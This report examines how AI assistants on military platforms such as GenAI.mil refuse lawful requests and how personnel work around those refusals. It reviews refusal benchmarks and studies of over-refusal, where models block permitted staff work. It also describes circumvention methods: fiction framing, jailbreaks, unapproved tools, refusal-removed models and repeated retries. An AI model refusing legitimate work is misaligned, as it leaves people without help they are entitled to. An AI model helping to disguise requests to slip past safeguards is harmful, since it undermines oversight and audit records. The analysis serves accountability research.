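# How military personnel work around AI refusals, and what that does to accountability and configuration control

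## What are refusals, and which AI assistants do military personnel use?

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and draft text in reply to typed requests. Each one runs on a large language model, software that has learned from a very large amount of writing to produce plausible text. The US armed forces began giving these assistants to their personnel in 2024, and by late 2026 more than half of the Defense Department's three million people had used one, mostly for office work. The companies that build the models train them to refuse requests that look dangerous. Much routine military work looks dangerous, so the assistants sometimes refuse to help with part of a user's job. Users who get around a refusal informally may then rely on something that nobody tested, approved or recorded.

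A hypothetical but ordinary case shows how this happens. A staff officer has an hour to finish the artillery section of an exercise plan. To keep friendly troops at a safe distance, the officer asks an approved assistant how far the fragments of a common shell travel. The question is lawful, and the answer is in a manual. The assistant replies that it cannot give information about injuring people with explosives, and the officer must still finish the section within the hour.

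### Where a refusal comes from

A refusal is a reply stating that the model will not answer for reasons of safety or policy, but many unhelpful replies are not refusals. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) distinguish refusals from deflections, in which the model neither refuses nor answers but gives a generic overview or changes the subject. Deflections are harder for an officer to recognise than refusals because they can look like thin answers. The team also separates out replies in which the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and blank replies, which they presume come from separate blocking software. They work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models and argues that such models should never refuse.

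Most refusals come from safety tuning, the training that teaches a model which requests to refuse. Developers do this late in a model's development, either by giving it examples of good replies to imitate or by rewarding the replies that people prefer. Models tend to apply this training too broadly and refuse harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer asking how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A model with strong safety tuning may refuse to answer because the wording resembles a question about killing.

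*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces this to the training examples. A harmful request still contains ordinary phrasing once the explicitly harmful words are removed, and the model learns to connect that phrasing with refusal too. In the models' internal representations, the harmless questions they refused lay closer to this leftover phrasing than the ones they accepted. The same mechanism would account for the artillery case, since a question about shell fragments shares most of its vocabulary with a question from someone planning an attack.

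A runtime filter is separate software that blocks requests or replies while the model is in use. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a filter, Jev, that checks both. Jev scores each request for harmfulness, blocks it if the score is 0.50 or above, and otherwise passes it to the model. It then scores the model's reply and applies the same threshold. Jev receives the reply without the user's question, so a paragraph on shell fragments would reach it with nothing to show that it belonged to an exercise plan.

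The filter and the model can also disagree. Of 774 replies in which the model did not refuse, 481 were to requests that Jev scored at 0.90 or higher. An assistant with both layers can therefore turn down a legitimate question at either layer, on different grounds.

The organisation that runs an assistant can add a further layer by giving the model standing instructions that apply to every conversation. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, treats such instructions and later training as distinct ways of shaping refusal. Its classification includes a "generic" refusal, in which the model declines without making the reason clear. This makes it hard for a user to know the remedy, which depends on the source of the refusal. Only someone able to retrain the model can change its safety tuning, whereas a filter or an instruction is usually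 a setting. FitzGerald and colleagues put blank replies in a separate category because runtime filters are much easier to change or remove than the model's own behaviour.

A usage policy, unlike a refusal, is a vendor's written or contractual limits on what customers may do. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its model for "all lawful use", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), while Anthropic's insistence on narrower terms kept its Claude models off the department's main platform. Such terms bind the customer but don't change the model, so it may still refuse the artillery question under the most permissive contract, or answer something a strict contract forbids.

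Vendors can try to bring the two into line. Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military* relays OpenAI's stated aim that safeguards in both the model and the platform will support all lawful uses. Most models refused about one percent or less of the military questions in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), while the worst performer in the test by FitzGerald and colleagues refused 98.2 percent. FitzGerald and colleagues chose questions likely to provoke refusals, and they reached the general-purpose models through commercial services or ran them themselves.

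### What a user can do next

The officer has two clearly legitimate options. One is to do the task by hand, which here means finding the manual. The other is to report the refusal to whoever runs the assistant, so that someone can correct the filter, the instructions or the choice of model. With only an hour left, the officer will benefit less from reporting than the next user will.

A workaround is any informal way of getting a task done after the approved tool has refused it. An approved tool is an AI system that a military authority has cleared for specified users, networks and kinds of data. The four kinds of workaround differ mainly in how far the work moves away from the approved tool.

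A user who is refused can reword the request. The rewording may be honest, as when an officer adds that the question concerns troop safety in an exercise. The user can also invent a setting or role for the request, for instance by presenting it as fiction. This is one form of jailbreaking, which means using misleading or contrived input to make a model answer what it was trained to refuse. Rewording also becomes jailbreaking when the new words disguise what the user wants. Both methods keep the conversation inside the approved tool, but the record of a jailbreak may show a false purpose for the request.

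The officer might switch to another tool, such as a public chatbot on a personal phone. This is a case of shadow AI, the use of AI tools or features for work without clearance. Switching between two approved assistants is not shadow AI, and officials encourage it. In the official news story *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, Lopez presents the choice of models as a way to get "a first, second and third opinion".

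The most drastic workaround is to change the model. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can run and alter, and other people release versions altered so that they seldom refuse. When a user runs one of these refusal-removed models on a private machine, neither the vendor nor the military operator is involved, and the use doesn't appear in whatever records they keep.

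### GenAI.mil

For most American personnel, the approved tool is now GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's general AI platform for unclassified work. (The department also calls itself the Department of War under a 2025 order from President Trump, but only Congress can change its legal name.) The platform opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. Lopez reported in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (2025) that the invitation appeared as a pop-up on Pentagon computers and that some employees suspected a cybersecurity test. Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed by email that the invitation was real, telling every member of the department to log in and saying that AI should be "in your battle rhythm every single day".

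Although personnel were being encouraged to use the platform, those who spoke to DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site, that December had no clear guidelines for using it and were unsure how far to trust it.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government joined Gemini on the platform on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that all three have cleared Impact Level 5, the department's highest cloud-security authorization for sensitive unclassified data. They can therefore hold controlled unclassified information, which Oliverio (2026), in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, defines as sensitive government information that is not classified but still needs specific safeguards. Users may not put classified material on the platform, and a banner on the site reminds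 them what they may share. Logging in requires a common access card (the military's smart identity card) and a connection to the department's unclassified network.

The Department of War lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as the work that ChatGPT Mil supports. OpenAI and Pentagon officials also told reporters that they did not want the platform's models used for combat, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The artillery question is hard to classify under these statements because it is the kind of document-heavy planning work the platform is meant for, but it concerns a weapon's effects on people.

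Use of GenAI.mil grew quickly. Officials counted 1.1 million users by early February 2026 and 1.5 million by June, the latter reported in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 22 September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the total at 1.7 million, with about half a million using generative AI nearly every day. Yet *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributes its figure to another top official, and one week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever logged in. The officials may have been counting different things, or Mazol's total may have been out of date. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) had already reported 1.7 million at the start of the month.

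The number of refusals depends more on the number of prompts than on the number of accounts. The Department of War reported tens of millions of prompts in GenAI.mil's first six months. If the assistants refused one prompt in a thousand, there would have been tens of thousands of refusals. The true rate could be much higher or lower.

These figures mostly exclude personnel who work on classified networks. Mazol said in September that the department would also put frontier models (the most capable commercial ones) on its secret and top secret networks and into special access programs.

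### The older tools

Mazol contrasted the 1.7 million with roughly 80,000 users of generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration, in January 2025. The earlier figure looks low. NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot that the Air Force Research Laboratory opened in June 2024, drew 80,000 users in its first three months and about 700,000 before it closed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. Many of the people who now use GenAI.mil had probably formed their habits on other AI tools.

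Military personnel had also seen a tool's approval depend on which network they were using. In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT on its own networks over cybersecurity and data concerns, while the Air Force kept running it. NIPRGPT shut down at the end of December 2025, three weeks after GenAI.mil opened.

The Army kept its own tools. CamoGPT, which its AI Integration Center began to prototype in 2024, continues as a research and development platform, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* (2026). For everyday work, the Army set up a separate Enterprise Large Language Model Workspace, which offered more than 23 approved commercial models in January 2026. The Coast Guard was still improving its own assistant, Ask Hamilton. The Army's tools contradict Air & Space Forces Magazine's description of GenAI.mil in early 2026 as the only approved AI platform.

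Ask Sage, the commercial platform behind the Army's workspace, also continued under a new owner after GenAI.mil launched. Hunterbrook's *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?* reports that the contractor BigBear.ai announced in November 2025 that it would buy Ask Sage for $250 million. The Pentagon opened its competing platform a month later. BigBear.ai has continued to sell to the department. Its announcement *BigBear.ai Launches Expanded Generative AI Platform and Capabilities* advertises a device that runs models with no outside connection, for material up to top secret, and an option for customers to bring their own model. The question of which assistant an officer used can therefore have several legitimate answers, and on some platforms the tool's name does not identify the model that replied.

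### What testing, approval and logging are for

Testing is meant to show how a system behaves and fails before people depend on it. A former defense official described the work to Nextgov as "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, builds a closed environment for the model. The National Security Agency then looks for ways attackers might get in or the model might get out. The team also has to track users and their security conditions, and anticipate what they will ask. Work on ChatGPT Mil began in February 2026, and the product went live more than six months later. The published account focuses on security and describes no test of which lawful requests the model refuses.

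After testing, an official accepts responsibility for the remaining risk and grants the system an authority to operate, which covers the system as tested, for stated purposes and data. A user who stays within those limits can rely on the official's signed judgment about the risk, but a user who goes outside them has to judge the risk alone, often without the means to check that judgment.

An audit log is a record, kept for later review, of who asked what, which system answered, and when. If the exercise plan turns out to contain a wrong safety distance, an investigator can use the log to establish whether the figure came from the assistant, the manual or the officer's memory. The log can also reveal a pattern of refusals that no single user would notice.

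These records last only if someone arranges to keep them. When the Air Force closed NIPRGPT, its memo told staff that their chat histories and workspaces would no longer be available and that they should export or rebuild any critical content themselves. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reported that the Air Force had supplied no export tool and no clear guidance on what would happen to the stored data.

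## How often do assistants refuse legitimate military requests?

Published tests give very different refusal rates for military questions, largely because the researchers chose different questions and asked for different kinds of reply. The Defense Department has not published a count of refusals on GenAI.mil, so any estimate of the everyday rate has to start from these tests.

### Questions chosen to provoke refusals

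FitzGerald and colleagues reported the highest figures in March 2026. US Army veterans wrote the 221 questions in their main test without AI help, and the lead author had served 20 years in the Special Forces. The team wanted questions that were realistic, common in military work and likely to be refused by current models. Because of that last requirement, the results show how models handle difficult requests but not how often ordinary users are refused.

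The team asked 31 public models and three military ones the questions, then sorted the replies in two stages. A program searched each reply for about 60 words and phrases that often appear in refusals, such as "sorry", "policy" and "danger". Replies containing none of them counted as answers. For the rest, another language model decided whether each reply was a refusal or something else, such as a deflection.

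Neither stage worked well alone. The word search can't distinguish a refusal from a deflection, and the judge alone labelled many complete answers as refusals, typically because the violent content triggered its safety tuning. Three judge models agreed with one another on at least 98.6 percent of replies, but the team left a formal comparison with human judgments for later work. The method may also miss some deflections, because a vague overview with none of the listed words is counted as an answer.

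DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, answered 66.7 percent of the questions, the most of any public model. The median public model answered 28.5 percent. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus answered 39.2 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano answered 1.5 percent. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate, at 98.2 percent. MiniMax M2, another Chinese model, had the highest deflection rate, at 21.3 percent, and the lowest deflection rate was zero.

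Counting only refusals would understate the problem for some models. Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45.1 percent of the questions and deflected another 12.8 percent, and its replies to a few more were blank or claims of ignorance, so about a quarter of its failures weren't refusals. Results also depended on a model's settings. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1 percent of the questions when it replied directly but only 16.6 percent when it reasoned first.

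Training a model on military material did not by itself stop it refusing. EdgeRunner 20B, which the team's own company had tuned for military tasks, refused 96.7 percent of the questions. The OpenAI model from which the company made it refused 97.0 percent. A second EdgeRunner model, built on one from the French company Mistral, answered 63.7 percent, which suggests that the choice of starting model matters more than the military training. (The third military model was a refusal-removed version of EdgeRunner 20B.)

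EdgeRunner AI has a commercial interest in showing that other companies' models refuse too much. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) reports that the company has contracts and research agreements with the Army's special warfare school and Special Operations Command. The figures may still be right, but outsiders can't easily check them because the veterans' questions are private.

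Some coverage has also left out the context of these figures. A single Amazon model refused 98.2 percent of questions that veterans had picked as likely to be refused. The test involved no orders, but Defense One reported that the research found agents built on well-known models reject commanders' orders "some 98 percent of the time".

Measured refusal rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. In a second test, FitzGerald and colleagues had three language models write variations on the veterans' questions and kept the 1,500 that scored best for realism and similar qualities. All 34 models answered a larger share of these than of the originals. Claude 4.5 Opus answered 53.7 percent, up from 39.2, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 68.7 percent, up from 38.0. The machine-written versions may have been milder. The order of the models barely changed, with correlations above 0.9 between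 the two tests, so the results are more dependable as a ranking of models than as a measure of how often any one of them refuses.

### Tests in which models rarely refuse

*ARMOR 2025*, from a team at Virginia Tech, gives almost the opposite picture. The test has 519 multiple-choice questions, each with three options. Language models drafted them from official texts on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics, and people checked them against those texts. The reviewers also tried to keep violence out so that wording alone would not set off a refusal, but some remains. One published example asks what limits an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians.

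The highest refusal rate was 1.7 percent, from Qwen 3 Next 80B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba that refused nine of these questions. Only six of the 21 models refused any, and refusals made up 33 of the nearly 11,000 replies from all models, or about 0.3 percent. If anything, the count is too high, because the team treated any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal. The paper has two small inconsistencies that would not change the general result. Its accuracy table lists 20 models rather than 21, and its text describes DeepSeek R1 as refusing in nine categories, although the refusal table gives it only seven refusals.

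Both tests included some of the same models, so the choice of models can't fully explain the gap. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7 percent of the veterans' questions and none of those in *ARMOR 2025*. DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8 percent and 1.3 percent, respectively. The tests differ in how alarming the questions sound and in the form of the reply, and either difference might explain the gap.

A test on nuclear policy suggests that the form of the reply greatly affects how often models refuse. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) described international crises to eight models and asked each to recommend one course of action from a fixed list. In the escalation scenarios, the list included threatening and using nuclear weapons. The models gave about 380,000 replies and hardly ever declined. GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, failed most often, with just over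 200 invalid replies and five refusals in about 47,600 attempts.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, one of the eight models, failed to give a valid answer less often than GLM-4.7 did, which puts its rate below half a percent. Yet it refused 95.2 percent of the veterans' questions. The question format is a likelier explanation than the violent subject, which clearly isn't enough to make the model refuse. A multiple-choice question already contains every possible answer, so choosing one reveals little, whereas an open question asks the model to supply the information itself. This is an inference, since nobody has published the same military questions in both formats. If it is right, multiple-choice tests will underestimate refusals in staff work, where people mostly ask for explanations and drafts.

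### How a few hard requests affect the total

The high and low figures can both be accurate if hard requests make up a small part of military work. Suppose a headquarters sends an assistant 1,000 requests, of which 20 resemble the veterans' questions. If the assistant answers the other 980 and, like Claude 4.5 Opus, 39.2 percent of the hard ones, it fails on about 12 requests (20 × 0.608). The person responsible for the whole system sees a failure rate of 1.2 percent, while the officer who sent the 20 hard requests sees a rate of 61 percent.

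More generally, let *h* be the share of requests that are hard, *a* the share of hard requests that the assistant answers, and *e* the share of ordinary requests on which it fails. The overall failure rate is then

*h* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*) × *e*.

The example sets *e* to zero. Setting it to 0.3 percent, the average refusal rate in *ARMOR 2025*, would add about three failures and bring the total to 15. The share of hard requests affects the total much more. The table shows how many of 1,000 requests would fail at three shares, using the answer rates that FitzGerald and colleagues measured, with *e* still at zero.

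| Hard requests per 1,000 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude 4.5 Opus | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 12 | 20 |
| 50 | 17 | 30 | 49 |
| 400 | 133 | 243 | 394 |

Nobody has published the true share of legitimate military requests that assistants refuse. FitzGerald and colleagues describe the veterans' questions as common, but that is the judgment of experienced soldiers, not a count of real requests. The share must vary widely between jobs. A personnel clerk may never send questions like these, while someone who plans artillery fire or disposes of bombs may send them all day.

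The Virginia Tech team likewise warns that, despite its low figures, refusals can still matter because they tend to occur in high-consequence cases, such as questions about when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees. The operator then has to carry on without the assistant. The warning is plausible, but 33 refusals are weak evidence for it, and not all of them fit this pattern. Some concerned weapons control status, the rules on when a unit may fire, but Qwen 3 Next 80B also refused questions about the law of neutrality.

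Civilian cyber defence provides better evidence that refusals cluster. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students wrote the prompts to get help under pressure, so nobody had selected them for being hard. Across three models, 12.2 percent of the prompts did not get proper help, counting deflections and generic advice as well as refusals.

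Refusal rates varied widely by task. The models refused no requests for help reading system logs, but they refused 34.3 percent of those about analysing malicious software and 43.8 percent of those about hardening a system, which means closing off its weak points. They refused 30.5 percent of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2 percent of the rest. The same pattern may well appear in military work, which also includes some tasks that share their vocabulary with attacks and many that don't. The percentages probably don't apply to armed forces today, because the models date from 2024 and the users were students.

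### Newer models

Most of the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. The best public evidence on models from the second half of 2026 is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 models on mission analysis, the stage of planning in which a staff works out what the problem is before proposing a solution. Each model read a packet of ten to twelve invented documents and wrote a brief for the commander. In one of the ten scenarios, the United States enforces a no-fly zone off Cuba while preparing plans for regime change. The task is plainly military and closer to real staff work than a multiple-choice question is.

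Nineteen of the 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6, completed every brief. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, whose runtime filter stopped nine of its 50 briefs. All nine were among the ten attempts at two scenarios. The failure rate was therefore 1.4 percent across the 660 briefs in the main comparison, 18 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, and 90 percent for that model in those two scenarios. A planner working on either scenario would have found the model almost useless, even though it completed every brief in the other eight.

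The filter cut the briefs off mid-sentence and gave no refusal message. The model's shortest output was 101 words, though the prompt allowed 3,000. A user who received such a fragment might suspect a technical fault and try again, without learning that the subject had set off a filter.

These results don't show that newer models would do well on the veterans' questions. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues counted only the briefs that a filter stopped. If a model had left something out for safety reasons without saying so, the graders would have recorded an ordinary omission, and omissions made up about six in ten of the failures to meet a requirement. Mission analysis also involves organising information the model already has, whereas the artillery officer needs a fact about a weapon. No one has published a test of questions like the veterans' on these newer models, or on the government versions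 on GenAI.mil, which may refuse less.

Even a recent figure can go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company released Claude Fable 5 with a filter that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate many legitimate users but accepted it so that everyone else could have the model sooner. In August 2026, after several weeks of work on the filter, the company reported that an update had cut these diversions by about 85 percent. This was a civilian product and the company did its own testing, but the case shows that the rate can fall sharply within weeks while the model keeps its name. Users who gave up on an assistant may therefore have the wrong idea of what it will answer a few months later.

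### Did the refused requests deserve an answer?

A refusal is a fault only if the request deserved an answer. FitzGerald and colleagues say that all of the veterans' questions are legitimate, but readers can't check this because the questions are private. The public set is weaker evidence. An OpenAI model wrote its 1,047 questions, following instructions to produce requests that a well-behaved assistant should refuse, such as those seeking classified details. The team later filtered out questions about illegal activities, but an assistant may still be right to refuse some of the rest, especially on an unclassified platform. Other questions are impossible to answer, such as one that asks about the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment without naming a carrier. The team acknowledges that the set is often unrealistic and recommends it only as a stand-in for the private one.

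In November 2024 the contractor Scale AI introduced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that it had trained further for military use. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* describes how Dan Tadross, a Scale AI executive and Marine Corps reservist, demonstrated it to a reporter beside an unnamed commercial model. Tadross said commercial models had kept refusing questions about war planning even on the military's own secure networks. He said officers will "slam the laptop closed" if they ask for help in an exercise and are advised to seek a diplomatic solution.

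In the demonstration, the two models were first asked which munition a planner should use to destroy a hardened structure while limiting harm to a nearby civilian facility. The commercial model apologised and replied that the question was outside its scope. Defense Llama gave a long reply covering factors such as the target's hardness and its distance from civilians. The models were then asked what tactics Iran had used against coalition forces. The commercial model refused outright, and Defense Llama wrote several paragraphs on missiles, cyberattacks and naval forces.

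Scale AI's website showed a similar bombing example, and munitions and targeting specialists told The Intercept that both the question and the answer were poor. The user asked which JDAMs (bombs fitted with a guidance kit) an F-35B could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building with the least collateral damage. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb disposal technician, objected that asking for a JDAM already rules out the weapons that forces generally use to limit such damage. He also considered any advice worthless without more information about the building. The reply recommended three bombs of up to 2,000 pounds and got technical details wrong. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said the reply "completely fails" to match a weapon to the target while protecting civilians.

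The specialists were judging a picture on a website, and the reply in the live demonstration seems to have been more careful. Scale AI told The Intercept that the picture was never meant to represent the deployed model's abilities, and later added a caption marking it as a demonstration. But the criticism of the question applies however good the model is. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs the consultancy Armament Research Services, found it hard to imagine many situations in which someone would need to ask it in that form. He added that the answer would be even more dangerous for an analyst without munitions training, who would be less likely to question wrong technical data.

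That example shows a limit of answer rates, because the wrong answer on Scale AI's website would have counted as a success. The best reply to the bombing question would probably have pointed out the unsupported assumption and asked about the building and its surroundings. The sorting method of FitzGerald and colleagues has no category for such a reply, so it could count as either an answer or a deflection, depending on its wording and the judge.

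The objection does not justify every refusal. The commercial model refused a reasonable question about Iranian tactics in past events, and the artillery officer's question is reasonable too. Refusing either one withholds information the user is entitled to, although a wrong distance would serve the officer worse than a refusal.

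## What happens when users reword a refused request in an approved tool?

The officer who needs a fragment distance can reword a refused request and try again. This takes seconds and keeps the work on an approved tool. There is no known count of military users who do this, and no known first-hand account from one who has. The Defense Department could probably produce a count if it keeps the records.

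Published accounts of military exercises mostly describe problems other than refusals. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report on a week-long secret-level wargame that the US Army War College ran in May 2025. The players used Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI. It guessed at movement times instead of calculating them, reasoned poorly about geography and had trouble recalling earlier exchanges, but the article mentions no refusals. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports procedural failures but no refusals when an AI system played through a wargame by itself.

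This is weak evidence that refusals are rare. The organisers were not looking for them, and a planner who got an answer on the second try might not have mentioned that the first was refused. Tadross, the Scale AI executive, did complain of refusals on the military's secure networks, but he was promoting a model meant to avoid them.

### What civilian users do after a refusal

The best evidence on rewording comes from civilians who agreed to let researchers publish their conversations with chatbots. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, drew on 354,127 conversations with 15 models, focusing on those that began with a message a moderation program scored as at least slightly risky. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same request is sometimes refused and sometimes answered. This let Kireyev compare people who sent nearly identical messages but received different replies. In seven of the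 13 groups with enough data, a refusal reduced the share of users who wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six groups showed no clear effect.

Most people who wrote again after a refusal still wanted the same thing. Of their next messages that contained text, 58 percent retried or rephrased the refused request, and another 20 percent used jailbreak tactics. After an answered request, 6.5 percent used jailbreak tactics.

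These percentages leave out everyone who stopped after a refusal. Kireyev's counts imply that only about one in seven refused conversations continued (3,046 of roughly 22,200). Some of the other users presumably gave up, and some may have gone elsewhere. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study of people who use chatbots for mental-health support, quotes one user who came to accept a refusal and another who turned to Gemini after ChatGPT refused.

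Other users start again in a new conversation, which Kireyev's method cannot detect. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) did so in *The Garden of Forking Prompts* by linking similar requests for stories across conversations. When they could identify a prompt's earlier version, it was in a different conversation 94.2 percent of the time. After a refusal, 17 percent of sensitive prompts were the same text sent again within two hours, compared with 8 percent after other replies.

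When a series of related prompts included a jailbreak, the first one was in the opening prompt 83.1 percent of the time, before the model had refused anything in that series. Those users had apparently learned to expect refusals. If military users develop the same habit, the logs will contain fictional scenarios with no refusal before them, and a count of refusals will miss these cases.

Neither study gives a rate that applies to armed forces. Both rely heavily on WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free chatbot service, so their findings aren't independent. Many of the models are several years old, and 43.5 percent of the story prompts were sexually explicit or similar. Having to log in to GenAI.mil with an identity card should discourage soldiers from trying jailbreaks, but they also have work to finish, so they should be more inclined to reword refused requests.

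### Clarification and misrepresentation

Rewording a refused request is honest if the new version is true and the purpose remains clear. An officer might truthfully add that the question concerns troop safety in an exercise, which gives the model information the first version lacked. Choosing plainer or gentler words can also be honest. But an officer who claims to be a novelist, or presents a real operation as a story, is misrepresenting the request.

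Designers may well intend users to clarify a refused request. *ARMOR 2025* identifies military terminology as a consistent trigger for refusals, and a sentence of true context can distinguish a lawful question from the attack it resembles. The U.S. Army's *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT* already gives similar advice for ordinary use, telling users to define the task clearly and specify the objective. Better input can also improve the answer. In the NATO experiment, the AI system followed the rules of the game much more closely after the organisers supplied them in a structured format.

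Misrepresenting a request undermines the safeguard, because safety tuning is supposed to produce different replies for someone protecting troops and someone planning an attack, and often only the user's own words distinguish the two. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools* lists blocking "inappropriate content" among the capabilities of CamoGPT. A user who gets past a block with a false story is disabling an advertised feature on their own, even if the block was a mistake.

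Role-play can be honest. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a wargame that explored whether AI could usefully simulate an adversary. Role-play was the purpose of the exercise, so assigning the AI a role misled nobody. An officer who describes a scenario as an exercise is also being honest if the scenario was invented for one.

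Honestly explaining a refused request will not always get it answered. A runtime filter such as Jev checks the reply without seeing the user's explanation, and the model can't verify that explanation. Logging in to GenAI.mil shows that someone has access to the department's systems, but not that their job is to plan artillery fire.

The true context of a request may also be too sensitive to type. In DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025), Tyler Saltsman, the founder of EdgeRunner AI, warned that people paste in too much, including planning details and internal emails, to get a better answer. Several service members were unsure who could see their queries. Users may therefore think it safer to invent a setting, but a story that keeps the real details still discloses them.

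### What changes although the tool stays the same

An officer who gets an answer by misrepresenting the request is still using an approved tool on an approved network, but the approval gives less assurance about the answer. A model's results on plainly worded questions, such as those in the test by FitzGerald and colleagues, are poor evidence of how it handles the same questions disguised as fiction.

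If the officer presents the artillery question as part of a story, the answer can also change, because it has to suit the story. It might give one round number where a manual would list separate distances for different shells and levels of protection. It might also omit a warning that the figure does not apply to troops in the open.

No known study measures how often this happens with military questions, but *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compared human experts with language models in a wargame about a US-China crisis, found that changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' choices. The models are now old, and the researchers varied a scenario rather than disguising a real case.

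People may fail to question an answer that doesn't fit their situation. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 Army War College exercise in which a team asked Donovan for a plan and built on its first recommendation. After thirty minutes, the players realised the plan ignored their resource limits. One of them still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay."

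That team had asked its question directly. An officer who disguises a question knows to be careful with the reply, but colleagues who receive the finished artillery section do not know that the safety distance came from a story.

Getting an answer also does not show that the request was lawful. In *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of military decision-making, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more queries than Claude Opus 4.6 but scored lower on legal compliance when it answered.

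The false purpose in the log could mislead an investigator and will mislead whoever maintains the assistant. The maintainer will see a successful creative writing request instead of an artillery question that the tool should have answered, so they will have no reason to correct the mistaken refusal.

Users can also give a false purpose to hide misuse. The Defense One opinion article *Military AI needs guardrails* (2025) argues that armed forces should drop some commercial restrictions but will want others for their own protection. If many users routinely disguise legitimate requests, reviewers will find it harder to spot the few who disguise harmful ones.

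### The boat-strike query

The best-known military query that used an invented scenario apparently did not follow a refusal. Soon after GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, an anonymous user posted a screenshot on a Reddit forum about the Air Force. The user had asked the assistant to pretend the user was a commander who had ordered a missile strike on a suspected drug boat, then a second strike to kill two survivors clinging to the wreckage. The assistant replied that several of these "hypothetical actions" would violate Defense Department policy and the laws of armed conflict, and called the order to kill the survivors "unambiguously illegal".

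The details closely matched reports of a recent US attack. The user openly asked the assistant to pretend but did not mention the real case behind the question, so the framing was only partly honest.

The evidence for the exchange is limited to one anonymous post and one unnamed source. Straight Arrow News, a news site, found the post and contacted a military source with access to the platform, who reported getting a similar answer. Wilkins, in *Hegseth’s New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel His Boat Strike Was Completely Illegal*, retells that story, and Above the Law's *Pentagon Unveils New GenAI Platform* comments on it, but neither adds independent confirmation. The source's report makes a simple forgery less likely, but outsiders can't check whether the screenshot shows the whole conversation.

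The assistant answered the question, though the department's leaders did not welcome the answer, so the case is not evidence that GenAI.mil refuses legal questions or that an invented setting gets around a refusal. It shows how easily people can apply an answer about a hypothetical case to a real one. Above the Law credited the assistant with solving a legal question that had stumped the chain of command, but the law is fairly clear on the facts the user supplied in the prompt. Someone judging the real attack would first have to establish the facts.

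### How persistence changes a refusal rate

A refusal rate usually describes single attempts, but a user can try many times. Suppose an assistant answers 5 percent of attempts at some kind of request. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of the next, the probability that ten in a row fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The user then has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one answer. For a success rate *p* and *n* attempts, the general formula is

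1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The same arithmetic applies whether the user is entitled to the information or the assistant ought to withhold it.

An earlier refusal can make another more likely, because a model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far. Deshmukh and colleagues looked at users who had sent refused prompts again, both in the same conversation and in a new one. The repeated prompts avoided refusal 7 percent of the time in the same conversation and 28 percent of the time in a new one.

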